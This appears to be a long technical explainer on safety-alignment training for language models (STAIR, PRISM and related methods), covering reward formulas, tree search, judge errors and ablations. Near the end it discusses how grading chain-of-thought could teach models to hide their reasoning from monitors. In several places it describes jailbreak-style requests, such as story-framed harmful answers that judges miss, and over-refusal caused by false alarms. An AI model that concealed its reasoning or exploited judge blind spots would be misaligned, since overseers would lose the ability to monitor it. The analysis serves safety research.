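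### Constraints with an adjustable penalty

Another approach is to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping average safety above a target. The standard method combines the helpfulness score H and the safety score S into one reward, H + λS, and adjusts the weight λ during training. λ rises when average safety is below the target and falls when it is above, though never below zero. With a target of 0.9, a current average of 0.5 and an adjustment rate of 0.5, λ would rise by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2. Safe RLHF, a reinforcement learning method published in 2024, applies this approach to language models.

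At any moment this is a weighted sum with a = λ and b = 1. The refusal scores λ − 1 and the detailed harmful answer scores 1 − λ, so the harmful answer ranks higher while λ is below 1. The constraint also applies to an average, so an average S of 0.9 allows 5 per cent of answers to be unsafe, and all of them could be answers to the same kind of disguised request.

An adjustable weight suits reinforcement learning better than tree search. In tree search, a node's value averages the rewards of early and late rollouts, which would not be comparable if λ changed in between. A search could avoid this problem by storing the averages of S and H separately and combining them with the current λ, but neither VisuoAlign nor STAIR does this.

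Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They tested STAIR against SACPO, a constrained method that uses two rounds of preference training, and kept SACPO's published setting of λ = 4. With the Llama model, STAIR scored 0.88 on StrongReject under jailbreaks, while SACPO scored 0.73, the highest of the other methods they tested. But SACPO does not train the model to reason in steps or use search, so the difference is weak evidence about the reward formulas.

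### STAIR's three requirements

Zhang and colleagues needed a fixed formula for tree search and derived one from three requirements. The first, which they call "Safety as Priority", is that every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one, however helpful either is.

Under "Dual Monotonicity of Helpfulness", more helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one. This ranks a vague harmful answer above a detailed one, which no weighted sum with positive weights can do.

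"Degeneration to Single Objective" requires the formula to reduce to one of the two scores when the other does not vary. There must be a level of safety, C1, at which differences in R equal differences in H, and a level of helpfulness, C2, at which differences in R equal differences in S. If every answer to a mathematics question is safe, for example, R should differ from H only by a constant, so that the search makes the same choices as a search for helpfulness alone. Keeping the answers in the same order would not be enough, because Monte Carlo tree search weighs a node's average reward against a bonus for nodes with few visits, and changing the gaps between rewards would alter that balance.

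### The theorem

The theorem assumes that, at a given level of safety, each extra point of helpfulness changes R by the same amount. In symbols, ∂R/∂H = F(S), where F is a continuous function of safety alone. It also assumes that R is smooth (twice differentiable) and that C1 is not zero. Under these assumptions, the requirements on monotonicity and degeneration hold if and only if

R = F(S)·H + S − C2·F(S) + c

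where c is any constant, F(0) = 0, F(C1) = 1, and F(S) is positive for positive S and negative for negative S. Since F(C1) is positive, C1 has to be positive too.

The proof is short. Because R changes with H at the rate F(S), it must have the form F(S)·H + G(S), where G depends only on safety. At S = C1, two answers with helpfulness H₁ and H₂ differ in reward by F(C1)·(H₁ − H₂). This has to equal H₁ − H₂, so F(C1) = 1. At H = C2, the reward is C2·F(S) + G(S), which has to equal S plus a constant, and so G(S) = S − C2·F(S) + c. Monotonicity fixes the sign of F on either side of zero, and continuity then makes F(0) = 0. In the other direction, substituting the formula back into the two requirements confirms that it meets them. (One intermediate line in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues has a minus sign where a plus belongs, but the result is correct.)

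A weighted sum is not in this family because its F(S) is the constant b, which is positive even for unsafe answers. The assumption about ∂R/∂H also rules out some reasonable formulas, such as one in which going from a useless answer to an adequate one adds more reward than going from a good answer to an excellent one. Such a formula might still meet the requirements on safety and monotonicity.

Zhang and colleagues chose F(S) = S, C1 = 1, C2 = −1 and c = 0, which gives

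R = S·H + 2S = S(H + 2)

The helpful safe answer gets 3, the refusal 1, the vague harmful answer −1 and the detailed harmful answer −3, which is the order most people would choose. The table compares this formula with the others, using illustrative values for the weights, the penalty and λ.

| Formula | Refusal | Helpful safe | Vague harmful | Detailed harmful | Developed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
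| Weighted sum, 2S + H | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 | Tree search (VisuoAlign) |
| Gate with a penalty of −4, H from 1 to 4 | 1 | 4 | −4 | −4 | Reinforcement learning (SafeSearch) |
| Product S × H, S of 0 or 1, H from 1 to 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Reinforcement learning (SafeSearch's stated goal) |
| Constraint, H + λS with λ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Reinforcement learning (Safe RLHF) |
| S·H + 2S | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | Tree search (STAIR) |

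### What makes safety come first

The theorem does not guarantee the priority of safety. For example, the plain product S·H belongs to the theorem's family of formulas, with F(S) = S, C2 = 1 and c = 0, but it ranks the vague harmful answer above the refusal.

With F(S) = S, the general formula becomes R = S(H + 1 − C2), leaving out c, which shifts all rewards equally. The bracket is smallest when H = −1, where it equals −C2. Safety comes first exactly when C2 is negative, because the bracket is then positive for every answer, so safe answers get positive rewards and unsafe ones get negative rewards. If C2 is 0, the refusal and the vague harmful answer both get a reward of 0. If C2 is positive, the bracket is negative for the least helpful answers, and the refusal gets a lower reward than the vague harmful answer.

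When S is 1 or −1, the lowest reward for a safe answer is −C2 and the highest for an unsafe answer is C2. The gap between them is widest, at 2, when C2 = −1, the lowest value the theorem allows. The general formula is then R = F(S)·(H + 1) + S. Because H + 1 is never negative, R has the same sign as S for every permitted F. This also holds on a continuous safety scale, so an answer with S = 0.1 always gets a higher reward than one with S = −0.1, which no fixed weighted sum can guarantee.

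STAIR's judge gives only two safety labels, so the system makes little use of this generality. For a safe answer, the formula gives H + 2, the same as the weighted sum 2S + H. For an unsafe answer, it gives −H − 2, while the weighted sum gives H − 2. The only practical effect of multiplying S by H is therefore to reverse the order of the unsafe answers.

### Safe answers and risky steps

Safety is guaranteed priority when final answers are compared, but not when the search compares reasoning steps, because a step's value is an average. Suppose one step in response to the deepfake request always leads to a refusal, so its value is 1. Another leads to the helpful safe answer in 70 per cent of rollouts and to the detailed harmful answer in the other 30 per cent. Its value is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, so the search ranks it higher.

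The search chooses the mixed step as long as fewer than one third of its rollouts end in detailed harm. Under the weighted sum 2S + H the limit would be one half, and under a SafeSearch-style gate with a penalty of −4 it would be 37.5 per cent. The penalty for detailed harm thus determines how risky a step can be and still be chosen for its useful answers.

Preferring the mixed step may be reasonable, because the search can continue below it and find which later steps lead to harmful answers, and training can then teach the model to avoid them. A step that always ends in refusal offers no such opportunity. But the model may learn to favour the mixed step without learning well enough how to continue from it. For the guarantee to hold for steps as well, the method would need an extra rule, such as discarding any step with more than a set share of unsafe rollouts.

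### Testing other formulas

The conference version of the paper includes an ablation that tests how much the choice of formula matters. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with four formulas from the theorem's family, using 1,000 safety prompts and 1,000 helpfulness prompts for each. They then gave the format-trained Llama model one round of step-level preference training on the results. They measured safety under jailbreaks with StrongReject and general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, which reports how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's.

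The four formulas must have the signs shown below to satisfy the theorem with C1 = 1 and put safety first. The rewards and the risk limit follow from these formulas. The risk limit is the share of detailed harm below which a mixed step scores higher than a step that always leads to refusal.

| F(S) and C2 | Refusal | Helpful safe | Vague harmful | Detailed harmful | Risk limit | StrongReject | AlpacaEval |
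|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, −1 (STAIR) | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 33% | 0.6712 | 32.59% |
| S, −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 40% | 0.6633 | 32.33% |
| 2^S − 1, −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 40% | 0.6753 | 31.91% |
| 2S − S², −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −7 | 20% | 0.6688 | 32.18% |
| Before this training | | | | | | 0.6536 | 30.02% |

All four formulas improved both scores, and the differences between them were small. They also raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 86.05 per cent to between 86.16 and 87.64, and on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers from 83.13 per cent to between 83.41 and 86.17. Zhang and colleagues call the differences between formulas insignificant, and conclude that the experiment confirms their theoretical result and shows that the three properties are critical.

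The second part of that conclusion does not follow. If all four formulas have the three properties, the experiment did not test a formula that lacks one, and such a formula might have done just as well. The results do support the claim that the choice among formulas with these properties matters little, at least after one short round of training.

Even this finding is weaker than it appears, because the four formulas are nearly the same when S can only be 1 or −1. The three with C2 = −1 agree on the reward for every safe answer and for the vague harmful answer, and differ only in how heavily they penalise more detailed harm. The formula with C2 = −0.5 lowers every safe reward by half a point, which leaves the differences between safe answers unchanged. On the 1,000 helpfulness prompts, almost every answer should be safe, so all four formulas amount to H plus a constant and the searches should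 differ only by chance.

The risk limits range from 20 to 40 per cent, but they matter only for requests that can lead to either a useful safe answer or a detailed harmful one. STAIR's model learns to refuse requests like those in StrongReject, so the effect can rarely appear in the test.

The measurements are also too imprecise to rank the formulas. StrongReject scores differ by 0.012 between the best and worst formula, while the gains over the starting model range from 0.010 to 0.022. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary over repeated runs. On AlpacaEval, the formulas differ by 0.68 percentage points. The format-trained model scores 31.21 per cent in the paper's main results but 30.02 per cent in the ablation, so something other than the reward changed the score by more than the choice of formula did.

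A better test would use formulas that break the requirements. Changing only C2, from −1 to 1, gives the plain product S·H, which ranks the vague harmful answer above the refusal. If the model trained with it resisted jailbreaks as well as the others, giving safety priority could hardly be critical. Testing the weighted sum 2S + H would show whether the order of harmful answers matters, because it gives safe answers the same rewards as STAIR's formula. The product would probably do worse, since it rewards vague compliance with harmful requests. The weighted sum might come close to STAIR, particularly if most of the useful training pairs contrast a safe step with an unsafe one. Each formula would need several training runs to separate its effect from chance.

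### The cost of a wrong safety label

Since R = S(H + 2), switching the safety label between 1 and −1 changes the reward by 2(H + 2), which is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points for the five helpfulness grades, from lowest to highest. A wrong label moves the reward for a refusal between 1 and −1, and the reward for the most helpful answers between 3 and −3, the full range of the scale. Under the weighted sum 2S + H, a wrong label changes the reward by 4 points at every grade.

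STAIR's formula is therefore more sensitive to false alarms about very helpful answers. If the judge wrongly flags a share p of the fully helpful safe answers from some step, their average reward is 3 − 6p, which falls below the 1 point for a correctly labelled refusal once p exceeds one third. Under the weighted sum, the threshold is one half. The margin is smaller for less helpful answers. A safe answer with the second-lowest grade (H = −0.5) earns 1.5 points when correctly labelled, and the average for such answers drops below 1 when the judge flags more than one in six. In the hypothetical audit described earlier, the judge flagged one in five safe answers to alarming but harmless requests. At that rate, the search would rank a refusal above a slightly helpful answer, which is one way over-refusal could enter the training data.

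STAIR's formula tolerates more missed harm than the weighted sum 2S + H, but fewer false alarms about the most helpful answers. If the judge misses a share m of fully detailed harmful answers, those answers average −3 + 6m under STAIR's formula, so they beat a refusal only when m is above two thirds. Under the weighted sum, they beat a refusal when m is above one half. STAIR's choice is reasonable for a safety method, but it does not help against errors that depend on style. If the judge passes nearly every harmful answer written as a story, m is close to 1 for those answers, and they average close to 3 points, about as much as the best safe answer.

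The conference version also mentions a rule that partly replaces the judge. For some questions with clear risks, Zhang and colleagues calculated the reward from the answer's length and whether it contained the word "sorry". This rule can prevent the judge from marking an obvious refusal as unsafe, but that error lowers the reward by only 2 points. The 6-point errors involve detailed answers, many of them to disguised requests whose risks are not clear. The rule could also strengthen the link between safety and apology, although checking the length presumably keeps a long harmful answer from passing as a refusal because it opens with an apology.

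A finer safety score would reduce the effect of some of the judge's errors. The judge could estimate the probability P that an answer is safe, and a program could convert it into a score S = 2P − 1. An estimate of 60 per cent would give S = 0.2. Even with the highest helpfulness grade, the answer's reward would then be 0.6 instead of 3, and a clear refusal would get more than 0.6. The theorem already allows for such scores. They would help only when the judge's wrong estimates are not close to 0 or 1. If the judge mistakes a disguised request for a harmless one and estimates a probability near 1, the harmful answer would still get nearly the full safety score.

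## Running the search and crediting individual reasoning steps

The formula R = S(H + 2) gives every final answer a reward. But STAIR trains on single reasoning steps, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search to estimate how much each step contributed to the answers that followed it. Zhang and colleagues changed the reward and mostly kept the rest of the standard method.

### One round of the search

For each training prompt, a program starts a tree with the prompt as its only node. It then repeats the following round 200 times.

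1. Select a node. Starting at the prompt, the program moves to the child with the highest value of v + c√(ln N / n), and continues downwards in the same way until it reaches a node without children. Here v is the child's node value, n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant.
2. Extend the tree. If the search has visited the selected node before, and the node is not a final answer, the model writes four alternative next steps. The program adds all four to the tree and picks one at random.
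3. Roll out. The model continues from there to a final answer.
4. Score the answer. The model rates its answer for safety and helpfulness, and the program computes R.
5. Update the path. The program adds one visit to every node between the chosen step and the prompt, and recalculates their averages.

The search follows the usual convention and selects unvisited children first. It uses only the reward from each rollout and does not add the rollout's reasoning to the tree. After the last round, the program runs one rollout from every step that still has none, so that each step has a value when it later pairs good steps with bad ones for training.

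The term c√(ln N / n) is a bonus for steps that the search has rarely tried. With c = 1.5 and 100 visits to the parent, a child with one visit gets a bonus of 3.2 points, a child with four visits gets 1.6, and a child with 25 visits gets 0.6. If the search keeps visiting a child's siblings instead, the child's bonus grows very slowly, in proportion to √(ln N).

### The settings

Zhang and colleagues give few reasons for their settings. They say that c balances trying new steps against returning to good ones, and that they changed the sampling settings when they needed more variety. The effect of each setting is easy enough to work out, though.

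The number of children and the number of rounds have to suit the length of the reasoning. With four children per node, a prompt that needs one reasoning step has a tree of at most 4 steps and 16 final answers, so a 200-round search that follows the published pseudocode will score the same finished answers repeatedly. With four reasoning steps, the tree can have 1,364 nodes, and 200 rounds reach only a small part of them. More children would give the search more alternatives at each point but fewer visits to each.

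The model writes steps and rollouts at a *temperature* of 1.2. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, and a value above 1 makes unlikely words somewhat more likely. For example, if two words normally have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, a temperature of 1.2 changes these to about 76 and 24. The added variety matters because a model fresh from format training tends to begin every chain in much the same way, and four nearly identical steps would give the search nothing to compare. To keep the text coherent, the model chooses only among the 50 most likely words, and among those only from the most likely ones that together make up 90 per cent of the probability.

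The constant c = 1.5 has the largest effect on how the search treats harmful prompts, as an example with small numbers shows.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The prompt is the debate-class jailbreak, which asks for a bot that posts provocative opinions. The model has written two alternative first steps. Step A names the risk that such a bot would spread hate speech, and step B plans the program. The search has made two rollouts from each step.

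| Rollout | S | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A: a refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| From A: advice on holding the debate without a bot | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| From B: a complete program | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| From B: a rough outline of the program | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Step A has a node value of 1.5 and step B has −2.25. A search for helpfulness alone would average H instead, giving A −0.5 and B 0.25, and would continue developing the bot.

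With four visits in total and two to each step, both steps get a bonus of 1.5 × √(ln 4 / 2) = 1.25. A scores 2.75 and B scores −1.00, so the search selects A. The search has visited A before, so the model writes four continuations of it and rolls out one. If that rollout ends in a safe, fully helpful answer, worth 3, A's value rises to (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 and the average at the prompt rises from −0.375 to 0.3.

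B gets no further visits. Even if A's value stays at 1.5, B's bonus grows to only 2.44 after 200 visits, so B scores 0.19 and A scores 1.75. Because their values differ by 3.75, the search would need more than a quarter of a million visits before it chose B again.

Giving up on B is right in this case and saves rollouts, but the decision is based on two ratings and could have been based on one. If the complete program had come first, B would have had a value of −3 after one rollout, and the search would not have tried it again within 200 rounds. If the rough outline had come first, the search would have taken about 125 visits to return to B.

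### How one bad rating can close a branch

The standard selection rule assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and uses c = √2, about 1.4. STAIR's rewards run from −3 to 3, a range of 6 points, so keeping the same balance would require a c of about 8.5. The search would then return to B after four or five more visits to A, and B would get roughly 14 of the 200 visits, a small share for checking the first estimates.

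A constant large enough for harmful prompts would be too large for ordinary helpful ones. Nearly all answers to ordinary prompts are safe, so the rewards run only from 1 to 3, and the corresponding constant would be 2.8. With c = 8.5, the search would spread its visits almost evenly over good and mediocre steps. STAIR's 1.5 is about half the standard value for ordinary prompts and less than a fifth of the standard value for harmful ones. The program could instead set c for each tree from the range of rewards found so far in that tree.

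The low setting is most harmful when the judge wrongly flags a safe answer. For example, a user might ask the harmless question of how to kill a process on a computer. One first step plans a direct answer, and its first rollout ends in an excellent one, but the judge labels it unsafe, so the reward is −3 instead of 3. Another first step leads to refusals, each worth 1. The search would need well over a thousand visits before it tried the direct answer again, so the useful step would keep a much lower value in the tree than the step that leads to refusals. If the judge wrongly flags one such answer in five, as in the hypothetical audit, a fifth of these useful steps will be wrongly penalized on their first rollout.

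Other steps in the tree offer some protection. If three of the four first steps lead to direct answers and the judge's errors are independent, all three fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Requiring a minimum number of visits would also help. If each first step had five rollouts before the selection rule applied, the judge would have to flag at least three of the five to close the branch, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. The extra rollouts would take up 20 of the 200 rounds at the top level of the tree.

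The search tends to correct mistakes in the other direction. When the judge rates a harmful answer as safe, the step before it gets a high value, so the search returns to that step and later rollouts lower its value. Because the search abandons steps it underrates, random errors by the judge should make STAIR's trees too cautious more often than too permissive.

### What the averages do to the judge's mistakes

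Under STAIR's formula, detailed harmful answers score higher on average than a plain refusal only if the judge rates more than two thirds of them as safe. Suppose the judge mistakes a random 30 per cent of them for safe. With enough rollouts, a step that always leads to such answers would then get a value near 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.2, far below the refusal's 1.

The harmful step is more likely to outscore the refusal by chance when there are few rollouts. At a miss rate of 30 per cent, this happens 30 per cent of the time after one rollout, 9 per cent after two and about 1 per cent after ten. Since the search returns to steps with high values, a harmful step that scores well by chance soon gets enough further rollouts to bring its score down.

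However, a node's value is weighted toward the best continuations found so far, because the search visits those most often. It can therefore be higher than the average reward of what the model would normally write next. Suppose a step has four continuations, of which three always lead to helpful safe answers with a reward of 3 and one always leads to detailed harm with a reward of −3. An even average would be 1.5. If the search visits the harmful continuation only once in 100 visits, the step's value is about 2.9. That value describes what follows when something steers the model away from the harmful continuation. A model that answers without a search lacks this steering, although STAIR can also train it on the comparison between the harmful continuation and its siblings.

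This weighting makes systematic errors worse. Suppose three of the four continuations end in refusals, worth 1 each, and the fourth ends in detailed harmful answers written as stories, which the judge wrongly passes 90 per cent of the time. The stories have an expected reward of 2.4. An even average would give the step a value of 1.35, but the search sends about 90 of 100 visits to the stories and raises the value to nearly 2.3.

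### Where to attach the safety score

STAIR's judge receives only the user's prompt and the final answer, so a step's credit depends on the answers that follow it. PRISM, the system for vision-language models, uses much the same search, with c = 1.5, up to 200 rounds and three children per node, but treats the safety score differently.

A user may ask for help with a game and show the model an image of scrambled words that form a harmful request when unscrambled. The model might describe the image correctly, fail to unscramble the words, and then comply. If the penalty for the harmful answer travels back up the tree, it also lowers the value of the correct description. PRISM calls this an inappropriate attribution of blame, because malicious intent can show up at any stage, and the stages before it may be sound.

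PRISM therefore divides every reasoning chain into the same four stages: an analysis of the question, a description of the image, reasoning about both, and the final output. GPT-4o grades each stage for safety from 1 to 5, using separate instructions for each. At the first stage, it checks whether the model has correctly classified the question as safe or unsafe. At the second, the model should give a useful description of the image if the question is safe and refuse to describe it if the question is unsafe. Each safety grade applies only to its own stage. For helpfulness, GPT-4o compares each stage with a reference answer from an existing collection, and PRISM passes this score back up the tree.

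| | STAIR | PRISM | VisuoAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a safety score | The final answer | Each of four stages | Each intermediate state |
| Safety score travels back | Yes, as part of R | No | Yes, as part of a weighted sum |
| Helpfulness score travels back | Yes, as part of R | Yes | Yes, as part of the same sum |
| Safety judge | The answering model | GPT-4o, with human labels | Not specified |

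*VisuoAlign* combines the two approaches by scoring intermediate states and passing the rewards back. It offers some evidence that the search itself is useful, since replacing tree search with random sampling raised the success rate of jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 33 to 55 per cent.

The argument about blame is strongest when a tree has few rollouts. Suppose two equally good descriptions of an image each lead to a refusal half the time and to a detailed harmful answer the other half. Both have a true value of −1. With four rollouts each, their estimated values typically differ by about 1.4 points by chance, and a model trained on that difference would be learning from noise. With 100 rollouts each, the difference is typically about 0.3. In the long run, passing rewards back does not single out a correct step, because the same later failures also lower its siblings' values and only the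 comparison between siblings matters.

Keeping the score local also discards information about steps that look harmless but lead to harm, such as listing a platform's functions. PRISM's trees have at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes, so a search of 200 rounds could visit every node. On harmful prompts, where safety grades are not passed between stages, the tree therefore serves mainly to produce alternatives for GPT-4o to grade.

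### PRISM's results

On Qwen2-VL, a small open model, *PRISM* reduced the success rate of text jailbreaks from JailbreakV-28K, a large collection of attacks, from 15.71 to 1.46 per cent. SPA-VL, a competing method based on preference training, reduced it to 1.95 per cent. On MM-Vet-v2, a test of general ability with images, the model scored 48.9 with PRISM and 46.8 with SPA-VL, compared with 54.4 for the original model. VLGuard did better than PRISM on the harder half of MIS, which tests for dangers that arise from several images in combination. Attacks there succeeded 7.33 per cent of the time against VLGuard and 11.29 per cent against PRISM. But VLGuard's MM-Vet-v2 score fell to 17.7 because it refused many harmless questions.

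The methods in these comparisons differ in many ways, but PRISM also includes an ablation on Qwen2-VL that changes only whether safety scores are propagated back.

| Training | Attack success, small JailbreakV set | Attack success, MIS | MM-Vet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format training only | 13.2% | 30.1% | 38.5 |
| With preference training on steps, no tree | 7.8% | 6.9% | 33.0 |
| With tree search, safety scores passed back | 5.1% | 11.0% | 43.1 |
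| With tree search, safety scores kept local | 0.38% | 6.0% | 48.9 |

Keeping the scores local gave better results on all three tests, which supports the argument about blame. It is less clear how far the result extends, because the experiment covers one model without repeated runs, and the paper does not explain how the version that passes safety scores back combines them with helpfulness. The figures are also hard to reconcile with another ablation in the paper, where what seems to be the same model with only format training has attack success rates of 2.05 and 1.17 per cent on the two parts of the small JailbreakV set, compared with 13.2 per cent in the table above. This unexplained difference is larger than the gain from keeping scores local.

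A direct comparison with STAIR is less informative about this choice. The PRISM paper adapted STAIR to images and trained both methods on the same 1,000 examples. On the harder half of MIS, attacks succeeded 33.19 per cent of the time against STAIR and 13.00 per cent against PRISM. On an image-based test of general knowledge, STAIR scored 41.4 and PRISM 42.9. STAIR was designed for text and has no stage for describing an image, which could account for much of the gap on MIS, where the danger lies in the images.

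PRISM also depends on more outside help. Its judge, GPT-4o, is much larger than the model in training and receives the human label for each prompt's type of harm, so it doesn't have to identify the harm itself. When three other models ordered the same pairs of steps, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92 to 97 per cent of them. Agreement would probably be lower without the labels. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 models as safety judges, and 14 of them judged prompts best, final answers next best and reasoning worst. A likely cause, according to *ReasoningShield* (2025), is that unsafe content is easy to miss in reasoning, which is long and full of false starts and self-contradictions. A 7- or 8-billion-parameter model that scored its own steps might do considerably worse than GPT-4o with labels.

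### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

In STAIR, a model can work through harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse without losing any reward, because the judge scores only the final answer. That refusal earns 1 point, the same as a refusal after a short statement of the risk, so the search doesn't favor reasoning that leaves out the harmful details.

Other reasoning models do produce such chains. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, tested 15 of them on about 41,000 prompts each. Two language models graded the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 kinds of harm, from 1 for no concern to 5 for a severe violation. The researchers call it a *leak* when the reasoning scores 4 or higher on any kind of harm and the answer does not, and an *escape* when the reverse happens. In one leak, the prompt was about poisoning someone's food, and the model reasoned through methods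 and ways to avoid detection before refusing and suggesting a call to the emergency services.

For all 15 models, the reasoning was on average slightly more harmful than the answers. The largest difference, for Gemini-Pro-3.1, was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. Most responses were harmless, and the serious failures were concentrated in a few models, mainly three small open ones. Leaks are thus rare for most of these models, but an average over thousands of mostly harmless responses is a poor measure of how bad the worst ones are.

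A leak in the reasoning can cause harm despite a refusal if a user sees it, or if a program stores it or passes it to other tools. A judge that reads each step can penalise a leak directly. It can still miss an escape if it reads only the reasoning, so PRISM also has GPT-4o grade the output. But a low grade for the output doesn't lower the grades of the reasoning steps before it, even if they overlooked the danger.

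The length of the scored segment also matters. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) notes that reasoning may consider an unsafe idea and then turn away from it, so one safety score for a whole segment can miss the unsafe part. But a judge that penalised every mention of harm would discourage the step that leads to a refusal. For example, the model has to state what the bot would do to recognise the debate-class game as a request for a hate-speech bot. PRISM's instructions make a workable distinction by asking the model to identify the danger without supplying anything harmful.

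Some researchers object to scoring reasoning text at all, because penalising it may teach a model to hide its reasoning, which would make the model harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states an intention to cheat in its reasoning than if it leaves this out. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls it bad news that graders had access to the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and adds that Anthropic made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of what happened.

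The objection applies more directly to PRISM, where GPT-4o grades the reasoning itself and those grades determine which steps the model learns to write. STAIR's judge never sees the reasoning, so a step that looks safe gains nothing unless it leads to answers the judge rates highly. Training could still favour reasoning that reliably produces approved answers, whether or not it examines the risk. Penalising harmful details in a step would fix STAIR's failure to account for leaks in the reasoning, but it would also expose STAIR to the same objection as PRISM.

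## Training the model on what the search found

Zhang and colleagues use the node values in a finished search tree to choose pairs for step-level preference training. Each pair contains two possible next steps that follow the same earlier reasoning, one with a higher value than the other. The final answer counts as the last step, so two answers that follow identical reasoning can also form a pair.

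### Choosing the pairs

Four alternative steps give six possible pairs, and many of them would teach the model nothing or something harmful. STAIR keeps a pair only if the gap between the two steps' values exceeds one threshold and the higher value exceeds another. The researchers adjust both thresholds to collect the number of pairs they want and do not publish the thresholds they used. For illustration, the table uses 1.5 for the gap and 0.5 for the higher value.

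| Better step leads to | Worse step leads to | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and safe advice | Code for the hate-speech bot | 2 and −2.25 | Keep |
| Helpful safe answers | Refusals | 3 and 1 | Keep |
| Refusals | Refusals in other words | 1 and 1 | Discard, no gap |
| Vague harmful answers | Detailed harmful answers | −1 and −3 | Discard, better step too poor |

The minimum gap prevents training on differences that are trivial or due to chance. Without the minimum value, many pairs would teach the model to write the less harmful of two harmful steps, making vague harmful answers more likely, because STAIR's formula ranks vague harm above detailed harm. The minimum value removes most pairs in which both steps lead to harm, so this ranking matters less in practice. It has to be below 1 so that a step that always leads to plain refusals, which has a value of exactly 1, can be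 the preferred one.

Neither threshold accounts for the number of rollouts used to estimate a value. Suppose two steps are equally risky, each leading to a refusal half the time and to detailed harm the other half. Half of such pairs would pass both thresholds in the table by luck with one rollout per step, compared with about 1 per cent with ten. Many steps in a tree have a single rollout, because the program gives one to every unvisited step at the end. Requiring a minimum number of rollouts per step would filter out most of these accidental pairs.

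### The step-level loss

STAIR trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training. For each pair, the training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)] )

Here w is the preferred step and l is the rejected one. π(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred step, given the prompt and the earlier steps. π₀(w) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model that built the trees. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss.

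Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred step by 2 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, and lowered that of the rejected step by 3. The preferred step is now about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected step about one twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when the two copies were identical. With β = 0.4, the same changes would give a loss of 0.13, so further training could reduce it by much less. Zhang and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

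The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also be 0.47 if the preferred step had become 1 nat less likely and the rejected step 6 nats less likely. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO tends to lower both probabilities while widening the gap between them. STAIR adds a second loss term, with a weight of 0.2, that trains the model by ordinary imitation. The term's stated purpose is to preserve the step format, but if the model imitates the preferred steps, the term should also keep those steps from becoming less likely.

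The loss doesn't depend on the size of the gap between a pair's node values. A pair with values 3 and −3 counts as much as one with values 2 and 0. The scale of the combined reward therefore affects training only through the search and the thresholds.

### A warm-up and three rounds

The format training on just under 20,000 examples from GPT-4o is a warm-up. Its helpfulness prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. GPT-4o had instructions to analyse the problem first and to switch to safety-focused reasoning as soon as a risk appeared, so the model learns a way of thinking about risk as well as a format.

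The model then goes through three rounds of self-improvement. In each, the current model builds trees for 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 helpfulness prompts, rates its own answers, and trains once on the resulting pairs. The next round starts from the trained model. The second round also uses 1,000 jailbreak prompts, and the third uses 2,000. Zhang and colleagues excluded harmful requests that also appear in their tests.

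The model scores its own reasoning in these rounds, but the warm-up relies on a much stronger outside model and accounts for much of the improvement. Llama's StrongReject score under jailbreaks rose from 0.41 to 0.65 in the warm-up and then to 0.88 over the three rounds, so slightly more than half of the gain came before any self-scoring. Qwen's score rose from 0.38 to 0.74 and then to 0.85, with about three quarters of the gain coming from the warm-up.

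### What the ablations support

Zhang and colleagues tested two parts of this design on the Llama model: training on single steps instead of whole chains, and training in several rounds. They took the whole chains from the same trees and kept the number of training examples equal.

| Training | StrongReject | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 0.6536 | 31.21% |
| One round, imitating good full chains | 0.6222 | 28.10% |
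| One round, pairs of full chains | 0.6663 | 32.87% |
| One round, pairs of steps | 0.6955 | 34.48% |
| First round's data, three times as many passes | 0.6745 | 37.28% |
| One round on all prompts | 0.7342 | 36.96% |
| Three rounds | 0.8798 | 38.66% |

Training the model to imitate the good chains made it worse than it was after the warm-up, so the contrast with a rejected alternative seems to matter. Training on pairs of steps worked better than training on pairs of full chains. This is plausible because a full-chain pair also makes the sound steps in the rejected chain less likely, while a step pair changes only the point where two chains diverge. But the advantage is only 0.03 on StrongReject, with one training run for each method.

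The AlpacaEval differences are harder to rely on. The same one-round model scores 34.48 per cent here but 32.86 in another of the paper's tables, and the three-round model scores 38.66 here but 35.96 there. These discrepancies are as large as the advantage of step pairs over full chains (1.6 points) or of three rounds over one round on all prompts (1.7 points).

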